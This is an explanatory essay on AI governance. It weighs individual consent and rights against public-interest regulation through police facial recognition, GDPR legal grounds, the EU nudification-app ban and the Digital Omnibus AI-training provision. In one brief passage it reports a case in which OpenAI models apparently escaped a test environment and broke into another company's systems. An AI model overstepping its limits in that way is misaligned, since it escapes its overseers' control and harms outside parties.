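# Individual consent or the public interest as the basis for governing AI

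## What consent, individual rights and the public interest mean in AI regulation

The regulation of artificial intelligence draws on two ideas about who should decide how it may be used. The first is that each person should protect herself, so a company or public body must ask before it uses her data or uses a machine to judge her, and she may refuse. The second is that a legislature or regulator should decide for everybody. These ideas conflict whenever a system affects people who would give different answers, or people nobody asked. Some writers want individual consent and rights to govern AI, while others would let organisations use personal data without consent where society benefits. Other proposals would control AI's harms as states control pollution, put AI under public institutions, or let groups give and refuse consent together.

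Facial recognition in London is a concrete case. From October 2025 to March 2026 police in Croydon, in the south of the city, piloted fixed cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The software turns each face into a numerical template and scores its similarity to the templates on the list. Above a set threshold it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person, and it deletes the images that match nobody. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the pilot led to 173 arrests, and the police reported 10.5% less crime in the area than a year before. (A comparison with the previous year cannot separate the cameras from everything else that changed.)

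Londoners disagree about such cameras. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported a poll commissioned by a facial verification firm: 70% of respondents supported some police use, more than half wanted it only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, and 72% wanted the public to have a say. But the police cannot follow every resident's choice. The cameras scan residents who object as well as those who approve, and if the police took them down, residents who felt safer with them would lose them too.

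### What counts as consent

Consent is a person's free, informed and revocable permission for something that would otherwise wrong her or be unlawful. The EU's main data protection law, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and expressed by a statement or a clear action. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

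The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, explains how these conditions limit consent in *Process personal data lawfully*, its guide for organisations. Consent must be informed, so a streaming service that collected viewing habits to recommend films must ask again before passing them to advertisers, because its customers agreed to a different purpose. Consent must also be freely given, and employees can seldom give valid consent to their employer because they may feel unable to say no. The condition of capacity affects children. A parent must agree to online services on behalf of a child under 16, or under a lower age limit of at least 13 where a country has set one. Consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, but withdrawing it does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

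According to the EDPB, if an organisation could not in practice stop using someone's data when they withdrew consent, consent is probably the wrong basis for using it.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), judged it "highly unlikely" in its *Information Commissioner's Opinion* (2019) that people could validly consent to live facial recognition by police in public places. Private operators have also tried to rely on consent, but the ICO replied in a later opinion that walking into monitored premises is not sufficient consent, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *ICO offers insight on its policy* (2021). In that later opinion, the ICO (2021) also described a Swedish case in which schools had used facial recognition to track attendance. The local authority relied on consent, but the Swedish regulator fined it in 2019 because the imbalance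 between the two sides meant that consent could not be freely given.

People in the street do get notice. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced a first deployment in Bath for 25 November 2026 and promised signs outside the area that the cameras scan. Under the form of regulation called notice and consent, an organisation may act once it has disclosed its practice and the person has agreed. The signs provide the notice, and a passer-by who reads one can take another street if it leads where she is going, but nobody asks for her agreement.

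### How consent passed from medicine into data protection

Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, traces notice and consent to the handling of personal data in medical and scientific research. The method suits research because a researcher can describe the study to each volunteer, and the study goes on without those who decline.

Several countries passed data protection laws in the 1970s. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines to align those laws so that data could cross borders, especially for banking and insurance. The drafters kept the scope narrow to make agreement easier. The guidelines covered privacy and individual liberties, but left out groups and other areas of law that affect data. Tennison points out that domestic and European laws have largely stayed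 within those limits. The law's focus on individuals therefore comes partly from diplomatic convenience, as well as from principle.

### The six legal grounds of the GDPR

Even within data protection law, consent is only one of six grounds for using personal data lawfully, and an organisation needs at least one of them. The examples below come from the EDPB, and the last column follows Tennison's grouping of the grounds by the kind of benefit each allows.

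| Ground | When it applies | Example | Kind of benefit (Tennison) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | The person agrees to a specific purpose | A streaming service passes viewing habits to advertisers | Individual |
| Contract | The organisation needs the data to supply what the person asked for | A shop takes a customer's card details | Individual |
| Legal obligation | A law requires the organisation to use the data | An employer keeps social security records | Societal |
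| Vital interests | A life is in danger | A rafting company gives a hospital the details of an unconscious customer | Individual |
| Public task | The law provides for a task in the public interest | A medical practice checks its practitioners' qualifications | Societal |
| Legitimate interest | The organisation's interest is not outweighed by the person's interests and rights | A builder sends an unpaid bill to a debt collector | Collective, mostly for organisations |

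Five of the six grounds do not require an organisation to ask for permission. Under legitimate interest, the organisation must weigh its own aims against the person's interests, including what she could reasonably expect, but it makes that judgment itself. Whether this ground covers training AI models is disputed.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. The GDPR prohibits its use apart from listed exceptions, such as explicit consent and substantial public interest. A separate statute with a similar structure governs British police. Without consent, their use of facial recognition must be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, which the ICO calls a high bar. The law applies to every face the cameras capture, even those the system deletes moments later, so people who match nobody on the watchlist still have a legal interest in how their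 images are used.

### Consent, waivable rights and unwaivable duties

Consent, rights and regulation in general differ in who can release an organisation from its obligations, but people often conflate them in arguments about AI.

Consent, given beforehand, makes lawful something that would otherwise be unlawful. An individual right is a legal claim that a person holds whether or not she has consented to anything. Suppose a supermarket scans a shopper's face without her consent, on the ground of legitimate interest. According to the ICO, the shop must still let her exercise her rights to know about the scanning, to see and correct the data, and to object. Such a right is waivable if its holder can give it up or leave it unused, as when the shopper never objects and the scanning continues. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, observes that consent can itself work as a waiver, since people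 can to some extent give up the GDPR's protection by agreeing to the use of their data.

An unwaivable duty binds the operator or developer regardless of what anyone agrees to. Before British police use live facial recognition, they must complete an impact assessment of its likely effects on people. They must also have a written policy on how long they keep data, and build in safeguards from the design stage. The ICO says they must make sure that the products they buy have suitable privacy features, so this requirement also affects developers. The police would have to meet all these duties even if every local resident consented to the cameras. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for further duties, including independent tests for bias, and for a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force in extreme cases.

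The distinction matters because an argument against consent may not apply to other kinds of regulation. If nobody reads privacy notices, that is a strong argument against relying on notice and consent, but it hardly weakens the case for a duty to test for bias. A person can think consent forms are useless and still want strong protection for individuals.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

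Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right, and uses facial recognition to distinguish three kinds. Suppose a system wrongly matches people of colour more often than others. Some evidence supports this. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2025 tests of a common algorithm for searching stored images found more false matches for Black and Asian faces, although a 2023 analysis by the National Physical Laboratory had found no difference between population groups. Live cameras make few false alerts overall. Of the 2,077 alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25, 10 were false.

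A man whom officers stop because of a biased match suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, here the people of colour whom the system scans, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest of society at large. Everyone, whatever their colour and whether or not a camera ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. A biased system damages that interest in addition to wronging the people it misidentifies. Smuha concludes that public institutions should protect such interests.

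Tennison uses the same three terms but applies "collective" more loosely. If a program that sorts job applications discriminates against women, and fewer women become software engineers as a result, she counts this as a collective harm to women as a group, including those who never applied. Smuha's stricter definition, which covers only the sum of individual harms, distinguishes collective harm more clearly from societal harm.

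Consent suits some of these harms better than others. The man at the camera can, in principle, accept a risk to himself, but he cannot accept life in a less equal society on everyone else's behalf. Tennison finds a matching gap in data protection law, which treats benefits to organisations and to society as reasons for using data but gives its protections against harm to individuals.

### Aggregate effects and the public interest

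The sum of many people's individual interests is different from an interest they hold in common. An aggregate effect is the total effect of many acts or systems, and it can be large even when each one's share is negligible. A single face scan takes a moment, but police cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, according to POST. At that scale, people may come to expect the police to check who they are when they go out. Some already worry about this. In a 2019 survey cited by the ICO, 61% of people who were uncomfortable with facial recognition on public transport gave the normalisation of surveillance as their reason.

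The public interest is what serves the members of a society in common, as determined by some public procedure. Adding up opinions does not settle it, because a majority can sincerely support a policy whose harms fall mainly on others. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, found that 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. Black respondents were more likely than others to be opposed, and Black people are among those whom biased matching would harm most.

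Data protection law reflects the need for a procedure by requiring an organisation that relies on the public task ground to point to a basis in legislation. The organisation cannot simply declare its own purposes to be in the public interest. The British government followed such a procedure for police facial recognition. It held a public consultation that closed in February 2026, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed a statute and an independent oversight body. By contrast, North Tyneside council, in the north of England, runs watchlists on 193 cameras and had not consulted the public, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026). The council answers to voters, so its decision had some public legitimacy, but residents had no chance to comment before the cameras arrived.

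The word "consent" also appears on the public-interest side of the argument. The Home Office describes British policing as "policing by consent", and a campaigner quoted by Liberty Investigates complained that councils lacked the informed consent of their communities. Both mean the consent of a whole population. Strictly, collective consent is permission that a group gives or refuses through an agreed procedure, and it binds the members who disagreed. Each resident has a say in the decision but cannot opt out of it.

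### Where the question of consent arises in AI

The question comes up at four places in the making and use of AI, and the person stands in a different position at each.

Developers train models on text, images and recordings that people made or that describe them. In theory, a developer could usually ask these people for consent, but there may be many millions of them, and they may not know that their data is in the training data.

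AI systems also contribute to decisions about a particular person, such as whether she gets a job or a welfare payment, or whether an officer stops her. Asking for her consent is easy at this point, but she may not be free to refuse. Preston council, also in the north of England, told Liberty Investigates that only one of its cameras uses a watchlist, which is meant for people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the office where residents come for help with welfare and benefits, so people who need that help are in a poor position to object to it.

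One person's use of a technology can also affect others. Tennison gives two examples. A person who takes a genetic test reveals information about blood relatives, whom the testing company does not usually ask for consent. Drivers who follow satellite navigation may use a residential street to avoid a jam, leaving residents with traffic, pollution and a worn road surface. The navigation system need not hold any personal data about the residents, so they have no data protection right to invoke. Economists call such effects externalities, meaning harms or benefits of a choice that fall on people who took no part in it.

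Finally, some AI systems impose risks on everyone. Smuha's example is the use of personal profiles to manipulate voters, which can distort an election. Nobody can opt out of the result, including people who never shared any data or saw a targeted message. If such a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, one person's refusal would be enough to forbid the system. Without that requirement, some people will bear a risk they refused.

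## The case for individual consent and individual rights

Defenders of consent argue that an AI system should act on an identifiable person, for instance by copying her face or predicting what she will do, only if she agrees. Because their claim is limited to such cases, they can grant that some AI risks fall on everybody at once and that no one person's consent could decide whether to accept them.

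### Why a person's own agreement should count

People usually know their own interests better than a company or an official does. John Stuart Mill relied on this claim in *On Liberty* (1859) when he argued against interfering with adults for their own good. The claim is especially plausible for personal information. One patient posts about her illness to find others who have it, while another with the same diagnosis hides it from her employer. A regulator who set a single rule for both would serve one of them badly. The economists Berg and Davidson (2019) make the same point in *Selling Your Data Without Selling Your Soul*, arguing that what counts as good or bad information about a person is entirely subjective.

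This argument is more convincing about values than about facts. A shopper may know that she wants to keep her pregnancy private without knowing that her purchases reveal it. Berg and Davidson note that shops can predict pregnancies from purchasing data alone. So a defender of consent also has to require disclosure and hope that people understand it.

A second reason is that being able to refuse gives people some leverage over firms and states. Someone who can refuse to share her data does not have to prove harm, hire a lawyer or persuade a regulator. The firm must improve its offer or do without the data. Berg and Davidson quote the newspaper columnist William Safire, who wrote in 1999 that people might well trade personal information for an email account, provided that companies had to ask them first.

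Governments also collect personal information for taxation, national security and welfare, whether or not people agree. Berg and Davidson think privacy rights are weak partly because governments do not want to recognise such rights against themselves. If so, relying only on a public regulator is risky, because the regulator is part of the state it would sometimes have to restrain. But refusal restrains an organisation only if the organisation loses something. A platform with a billion users loses almost nothing when one person leaves. A Preston resident who avoids the council's camera by staying away from the welfare office loses much more than the council does.

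The remaining reason is that nobody should use a person merely for other people's ends, a principle best known from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic model on old scans. The records are secure, the patients lose nothing and the model will save lives. A patient can still object that her body and its records are not a resource for other people's projects, and that this project becomes partly her own only if she agrees to it. She can make this objection even though she can hardly complain that the hospital has misjudged her interests or has too much power over her.

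The principle that no one should be used for the benefit of others without permission matters most in disputes over AI training, where the Austrian privacy group noyb has campaigned for companies to ask people before using their data. It is also the hardest to accept without limits, because a state that always followed it could not collect taxes.

### Sexual deepfakes and the EU ban

All three reasons apply to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, video or audio of a real person naked or in a sexual act. "Nudification" apps make them from ordinary photographs. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 politicians in Europe, 138 of them women.

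Here the lack of consent makes the act wrong. If a woman asked for the same picture of herself, making it would wrong nobody. Humiliation or a lost job makes the wrong worse, but the act seems wrong even without such harm. A man who generates such a picture of a colleague and never shows it to anyone has still used her body for his own ends. There is also no public benefit to weigh against her refusal, as there might be with the hospital scans.

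The EU has now put this view into law. Lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban AI "nudifier" apps after global outrage over non-consensual nudes from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

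It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. That consent must meet the GDPR's conditions and be for making that material, so a woman who posts a holiday photograph has not consented to an app using it to make such material.

Many uses remain lawful with consent, and the European Union gives medical simulations and apps for trying on clothes as examples. Doctors may also use such systems to treat a patient who cannot consent, as in an emergency. The ban does not cover cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, or edits that make a picture no more revealing, such as a new background.

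Most of the burden falls on providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without making significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The European Union's list of possible measures includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider whose system is meant for sexual material should distribute it in a way that makes it possible to reliably collect and prove the consent of the people it depicts.

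Organisations that use AI systems break the ban only if they use them for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The AI Act's duties for users do not cover purely personal use, so criminal law has to deal with most people who make deepfakes at home.

This is very different from notice and consent. If the woman in the picture does nothing, the law treats her as having refused, and the company has to build its product accordingly. She does not have to find the app, read its terms or click a button to object.

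A companion ban on child sexual abuse material does not mention consent. No child or parent can make such material lawful by agreeing to it, and the exceptions cover activities such as criminal investigations and safety testing. The ban also covers wholly synthetic material, which need not depict a real child, so there may be no one whose consent is missing. One reason the European Union gives is that AI systems that produce such material risk normalising sexual violence against children. That would harm children in general, and individual consent cannot explain why causing this harm is wrong.

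### Owning personal data

Another version of the case for consent treats personal data as property. Berg and Davidson, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, want people to have property rights over their personal information so that they can control it and earn money from it. They argue that a market is missing. Firms profit from information about people who have no clear right to sell it or share in the proceeds. Economists since Ronald Coase have held that the parties to an externality can sometimes settle it by bargaining, which clear ownership would make easier. Berg and Davidson suggest that such a bargain may already exist, since Facebook and Google supply free services in exchange for data.

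Data ownership rules must specify who owns which data. Berg and Davidson distinguish data that a person provides, such as her Facebook photos, from data that a platform observes, such as how she interacts with other users, and data that it infers by analysing the rest. Following the economist Jean Tirole, they think it is obvious that she should own what she provides. She and the platform produce the observed data jointly, so its status is less clear. The value of inferred data comes almost entirely from the platform's insight and investment, so on Tirole's argument the platform should be able to profit from it.

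That division gives people the least control where AI is most powerful. A woman could own every photo and message she posted and still have little claim over a model's prediction about her health or politics. By contrast, the campaign group Privacy International wants everyone to have full access to data that organisations have derived, inferred or predicted about them. This is one of the standing demands it published alongside *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a submission of September 2026.

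Privacy International's position is closer to an argument from dignity, in which control over personal information protects the person rather than something she owns. The European Union justified the nudification ban in these terms, citing victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, said in the press release *AI Act* that nudification apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify real people.

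On both the property view and the dignity view, a company must ask before using someone's data. If consent works like the sale of property, a person cannot undo it because she regrets it, just as she could not demand back a bicycle she had sold. Under the GDPR, by contrast, she can withdraw consent at any time. The property view also gives no particular reason to object if poorer people sell more of their privacy than richer people do, whereas on the dignity view this is a reason to ban the sale of permission for some uses.

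Property rights would also give most people little to bargain with. Berg and Davidson concede that most private information is not valuable and some data may have value only in aggregate. A person whose record is worth a few pence to a developer gains little leverage by withholding it.

Berg and Davidson strongly criticize the GDPR, although it is the best-known law to set detailed conditions for consent. They consider it unwieldy and a hurdle to innovation, and would rather let judges develop privacy rules case by case while entrepreneurs try out tools such as blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Nudification apps pose a problem for this approach, which they proposed in 2019, because judges can only develop a rule once a victim discovers the image, identifies whoever made the app and can afford to sue. EU legislators, by contrast, had a general ban in force within a year of the outrage over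 Grok.

### Human rights duties that do not depend on consent

Human rights law protects individuals in a separate way, by obliging the state to respect and protect certain interests of every person, regardless of what they have agreed to.

Britain's most detailed recent statement of this case is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's inquiry lasted more than a year and received over 70 written submissions. It concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, and concluded that existing British law does not protect people adequately.

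The committee heard about harms including sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It also listed the scanning of people's faces in public without their consent, but did not conclude that those people should be asked for it. People often do not know that an AI system is affecting them, and even the system's operator may be unable to explain a result. A person could not solve either problem by giving or refusing consent.

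The committee was also concerned about who is held responsible. British law mostly applies when an organisation puts a system to use, and large developers can pass legal liability on to their customers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to find faults or prevent harm. A council that buys a system for sorting benefit claims, for example, may be unable to examine the model inside it.

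In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee called for a law with stricter duties for riskier systems. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. High-risk systems would need approval before release, and a single independent regulator would monitor AI and punish breaches. The committee also warned that including a human in an automated decision does not by itself make that person's involvement meaningful.

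The committee proposed to ban some uses of AI even if people consented to them: subliminal techniques, the inference of emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. It also recommended a ban on very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control. This last proposal has little to do with any one person's data and shifts the focus from individual rights to controlling risks to everyone.

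The committee also wants the new law to give full effect to an international treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in 2024. States that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, provide remedies, manage risks and set up effective oversight. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. The treaty leaves states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

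Rijo reports that Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it. Britain is therefore not yet bound by these obligations. Ratification alone would not let anyone sue under the treaty in a British court, because treaties change domestic law only when Parliament legislates.

The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November 2026. On 1 December, with no reply published, ten campaigners and experts wrote to the prime minister. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), they asked for an AI Bill that would, at a minimum:

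- place mandatory duties on everyone involved in making and using AI systems;
- prohibit AI technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money to hold organisations to account;
- ratify the Council of Europe convention;
- contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

None of the five demands mentions consent, although the signatories include Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, two of the groups most closely associated with individual privacy.

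Privacy International's September submission warned that people's rights to see, correct and erase their data, and to object to its use, are eroding because organisations can no longer tell what personal data they hold or what their systems produce from it. An organisation that cannot find a person's data inside a trained model can hardly delete it on request. The group also objected that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the British rules on automated decisions, had shifted the burden from organisations to individuals. It called for outright bans on live biometric identification, sentiment analysis and behavioural prediction, which would apply even to people who consent to them.

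These are demands for public institutions, and a supporter of public governance could endorse most of them, so the choice between "rights" and "institutions" is less stark than the debate suggests. The two sides still disagree about why the institutions exist and how far they may trade one person's protection for other people's benefit. The letter's demand for no weakening exemptions shows this disagreement most clearly, because a regulator that served only the total benefit would want to make exceptions whenever they increased it.

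Human rights law does allow some weighing of rights against other interests, but the state must justify the interference to the people whose rights it limits. The European Union, for example, acknowledged that the nudification ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but defended it as proportionate.

Starting from rights also affects what investigators look for when something goes wrong. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that people who treat AI risk as a property of models tend to favour technical fixes over accountability and remedies. In one of their examples, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. News reports described a rogue agent. Domino and Weedon would have liked more attention to the human design decisions that contributed to the breach, and to what it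 meant for users and other developers.

### Rights that people cannot enforce

A right is of little use to someone who does not know that an organisation has violated it, or who cannot afford to act. A woman may never learn that a nudification app has her photograph, and a job applicant may never learn that software rejected her. The Joint Committee therefore found that the right to an effective remedy was under threat.

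Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on 2 December, the day the EU's nudification ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green politician who had been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge a law, but the number of visits shows how much work enforcement will take.

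Organisations can help victims enforce their rights. The GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf, and lets EU countries allow such organisations to act without anyone's instruction. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, both organisations and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court under the nudification ban.

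Collective lawsuits spread the cost of a case and make small harms worth pursuing, but courts can limit them. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a compensation claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked in secret. The court held that, under the law that applied, each person would have to show damage or distress, and that loss of control over data was not enough. This requirement is a serious obstacle to claims over systems that do a little harm to very many people.

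Reversing the burden of proof would help in some cases. A submission to the Joint Committee, *Written evidence (RAI0087)* (2026), proposes this for victims of algorithmic discrimination. A rejected applicant would no longer have to show how a model she cannot inspect had treated her unfairly, because the organisation would have to show that the model had treated her fairly.

Regulators can also act before anyone complains, which matters most for people who do not know they are victims. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent formal questions to Google, Apple and Meta about how they keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The questions are only a first step, but they put pressure on the companies through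 which most users find the apps, which no victim could have done alone.

This reply depends on regulators having enough staff and money. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, which covers evidence the Joint Committee heard in February 2026. Ireland's AI Office has a leading role in enforcing the AI Act because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. The office was five months old when the nudification ban began.

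## The case for using personal data without consent when society benefits

Some critics think the law gives people too much control over data about them, because one person's refusal can deprive someone else of a benefit. The hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model on old scans, for example, needs them from very many patients, including some who have died, moved away or stopped opening letters. If it has to ask each of them, the collection will be smaller and more expensive, and the patients in it may differ from those left out. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies and found that patients who agreed to the use of their records differed from those who did not, though in no consistent direction. A model trained only on volunteers' scans might therefore work less well for people unlike the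 volunteers.

The argument extends beyond medicine. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE argues that developers and the people whose data they use often want the same thing, such as less biased models that represent more languages and cultures. Latvian speakers as a group gain from a model trained on plenty of Latvian, but one of them may still want her own messages left out.

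### Bambauer's argument against data as property

The American legal scholar Jane Bambauer rejects both the property rights that Berg and Davidson want and much of the European law that they dislike. In *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law* (2024), she writes that requiring consent for each use of data is "unprincipled, not to mention utterly impractical in the AI era".

Bambauer's argument depends on who settles a disagreement. Under a property rule, the owner does, so nobody may drive your car without your permission, however good their reasons. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, gives nobody that veto. Other people may drive their own cars past your house without asking you, and a disinterested public body decides what counts as dangerous driving. Bambauer includes legislatures and agencies among these bodies, along with courts, so what she calls a tort approach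 covers a good deal of ordinary regulation.

When a shop logs a customer's path through the aisles, it could be seen as carrying on its own activity or as taking something that belongs to her. Bambauer thinks that property rules make sense when the owner knows best how to use a thing and can decide without causing significant problems for others, and that information rarely meets these conditions. A patient cannot know what researchers might learn by comparing her record with a million others, and if she withholds it, other patients are worse off.

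Bambauer also responds to the argument that consent is needed because privacy is a fundamental right. Health and bodily integrity are fundamental rights too, yet European states protect people from accidents by managing risks, without giving each pedestrian a veto over traffic. This is a good reply to the claim that a fundamental right must include a veto, but a weaker one to the patient who objects to being used for other people's projects, because a driver who passes a pedestrian is not using her for anything.

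Bambauer proposes replacing consent with defined zones of privacy, where using data is wrong, and safe harbours, where it is lawful without permission. A legislature might, for example, forbid secret recording inside homes and allow research on securely held hospital records without consent. Lawmakers would also need benchmarks for judging new uses that fall in neither category. She wants the safe harbours to be broad, because their breadth distinguishes her approach from a rights-based law with a few exceptions. Lawmakers would have to protect people from risks they have no reason to know about, but also allow uses that bring some benefit to the company, the person or third parties.

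A benefit to the company alone is a weak standard for a theory that appeals to social benefit. The proposal also relies on public bodies to notice harms that victims cannot see. Where it leaves those harms to the courts, victims may have to prove damage or distress individually, like the iPhone users in *Lloyd v Google*.

Bambauer uses Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT to argue that individual control over data conflicts with AI safety. The Italian regulator acted because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting users' queries to train its models. Yet AI companies need to monitor their customers to catch dangerous misuse, and nobody planning an attack would consent to being monitored. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to keep logs and watch for problems after release. The conflict is smaller than she suggests, because the GDPR already lets an organisation use data without consent when another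 law requires it. She also describes the GDPR's legitimate-interest ground as fairly narrow, citing a 2023 judgment against Meta's behavioural advertising. But within eight months of her essay, Europe's regulators had confirmed that this ground could cover AI training.

### How the legitimate-interest test works

The EDPB (2024) issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish data protection regulator. A developer may rely on legitimate interest in some cases if it passes a three-step test.

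1. **The interest must be legitimate.** Fox Rothschild's *How Legitimate Is Your Interest When It Comes to Developing AI Models* (2024), a law firm's summary of the opinion, explains that the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot or a fraud detector can qualify. Profit can count too, according to the French regulator's guidance, CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, but a company cannot rely on an interest in a system that it could not legally deploy.
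2. **The use of personal data must be necessary.** The developer has to ask whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none. ICS's *AI Systems and Legitimate Interests under the GDPR* (2025) advises comparing the planned volume of data with less intrusive alternatives that would work just as well.
3. **The person's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest.** Someone who posts publicly under her own name, for example, is in a different position from someone whose friend uploaded her photograph.

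In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta's plan to train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In urgent proceedings, the court refused a consumer group's request for an injunction, finding that no milder method would work as well and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private.

So European law did not require consent for all AI training even before the current dispute. But a regulator or court may later disagree with the developer's assessment, perhaps after the developer has spent heavily on the model.

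### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The amendments to the AI Act went ahead separately and became law in July 2026. The proposed changes to the GDPR include a new Article 88c, which would name legitimate interest as a possible ground for using personal data to develop and operate AI. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), a guide by the Irish law firm William Fry, organisations would have to apply the three-step test for legitimate interest and give people an unconditional right to object.

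CERRE considered the article a real gain because it would remove legal uncertainty that had held back AI development in Europe. The European AI Forum also supported it, arguing that the uncertainty was driving AI training abroad and that the article would clarify the GDPR without creating an exception to it (EAIF, 2026).

Europe's data protection authorities considered a special AI provision unnecessary, because the 2024 opinion had already confirmed that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, took this position in a joint opinion in February 2026, summarised in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. If legislators kept the provision anyway, the authorities wanted it to refer explicitly to the three-step test, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to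 narrow GDPR protections*. They objected far more strongly to the package's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data.

The Council, where EU governments negotiate, rejected the new article in a compromise text of 15 April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the decision as final, but negotiations continued. By June the idea appeared only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but does not bind like an article. Governments were due to agree on the package at the end of that month, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that Germany and seven other states had asked for more time. In September companies complained in a *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital did not give them enough certainty. That same month, a leaked draft by Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations,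 restored the provision as Article 88bis.

The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany was hardly defending consent, since it had earlier proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether, as *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported.

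### What Article 88bis would change

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text would let a company use personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the ground of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The company would still have to weigh its interest against that of the person whose data it uses, as the existing ground requires. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply to all AI uses of personal data, whatever their legal ground.

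A company could not set out to collect sensitive data, such as health information, for training, and would have to delete any it found in the training data. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the information out of the model's output and away from third parties.

The Council would also add a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A developer who bought a dataset and could not identify the people in it would presumably need no legal ground to use it, and those people would have no data protection right to object.

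Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, defended the whole package, saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said it would help businesses operate across Europe while maintaining high standards of privacy.

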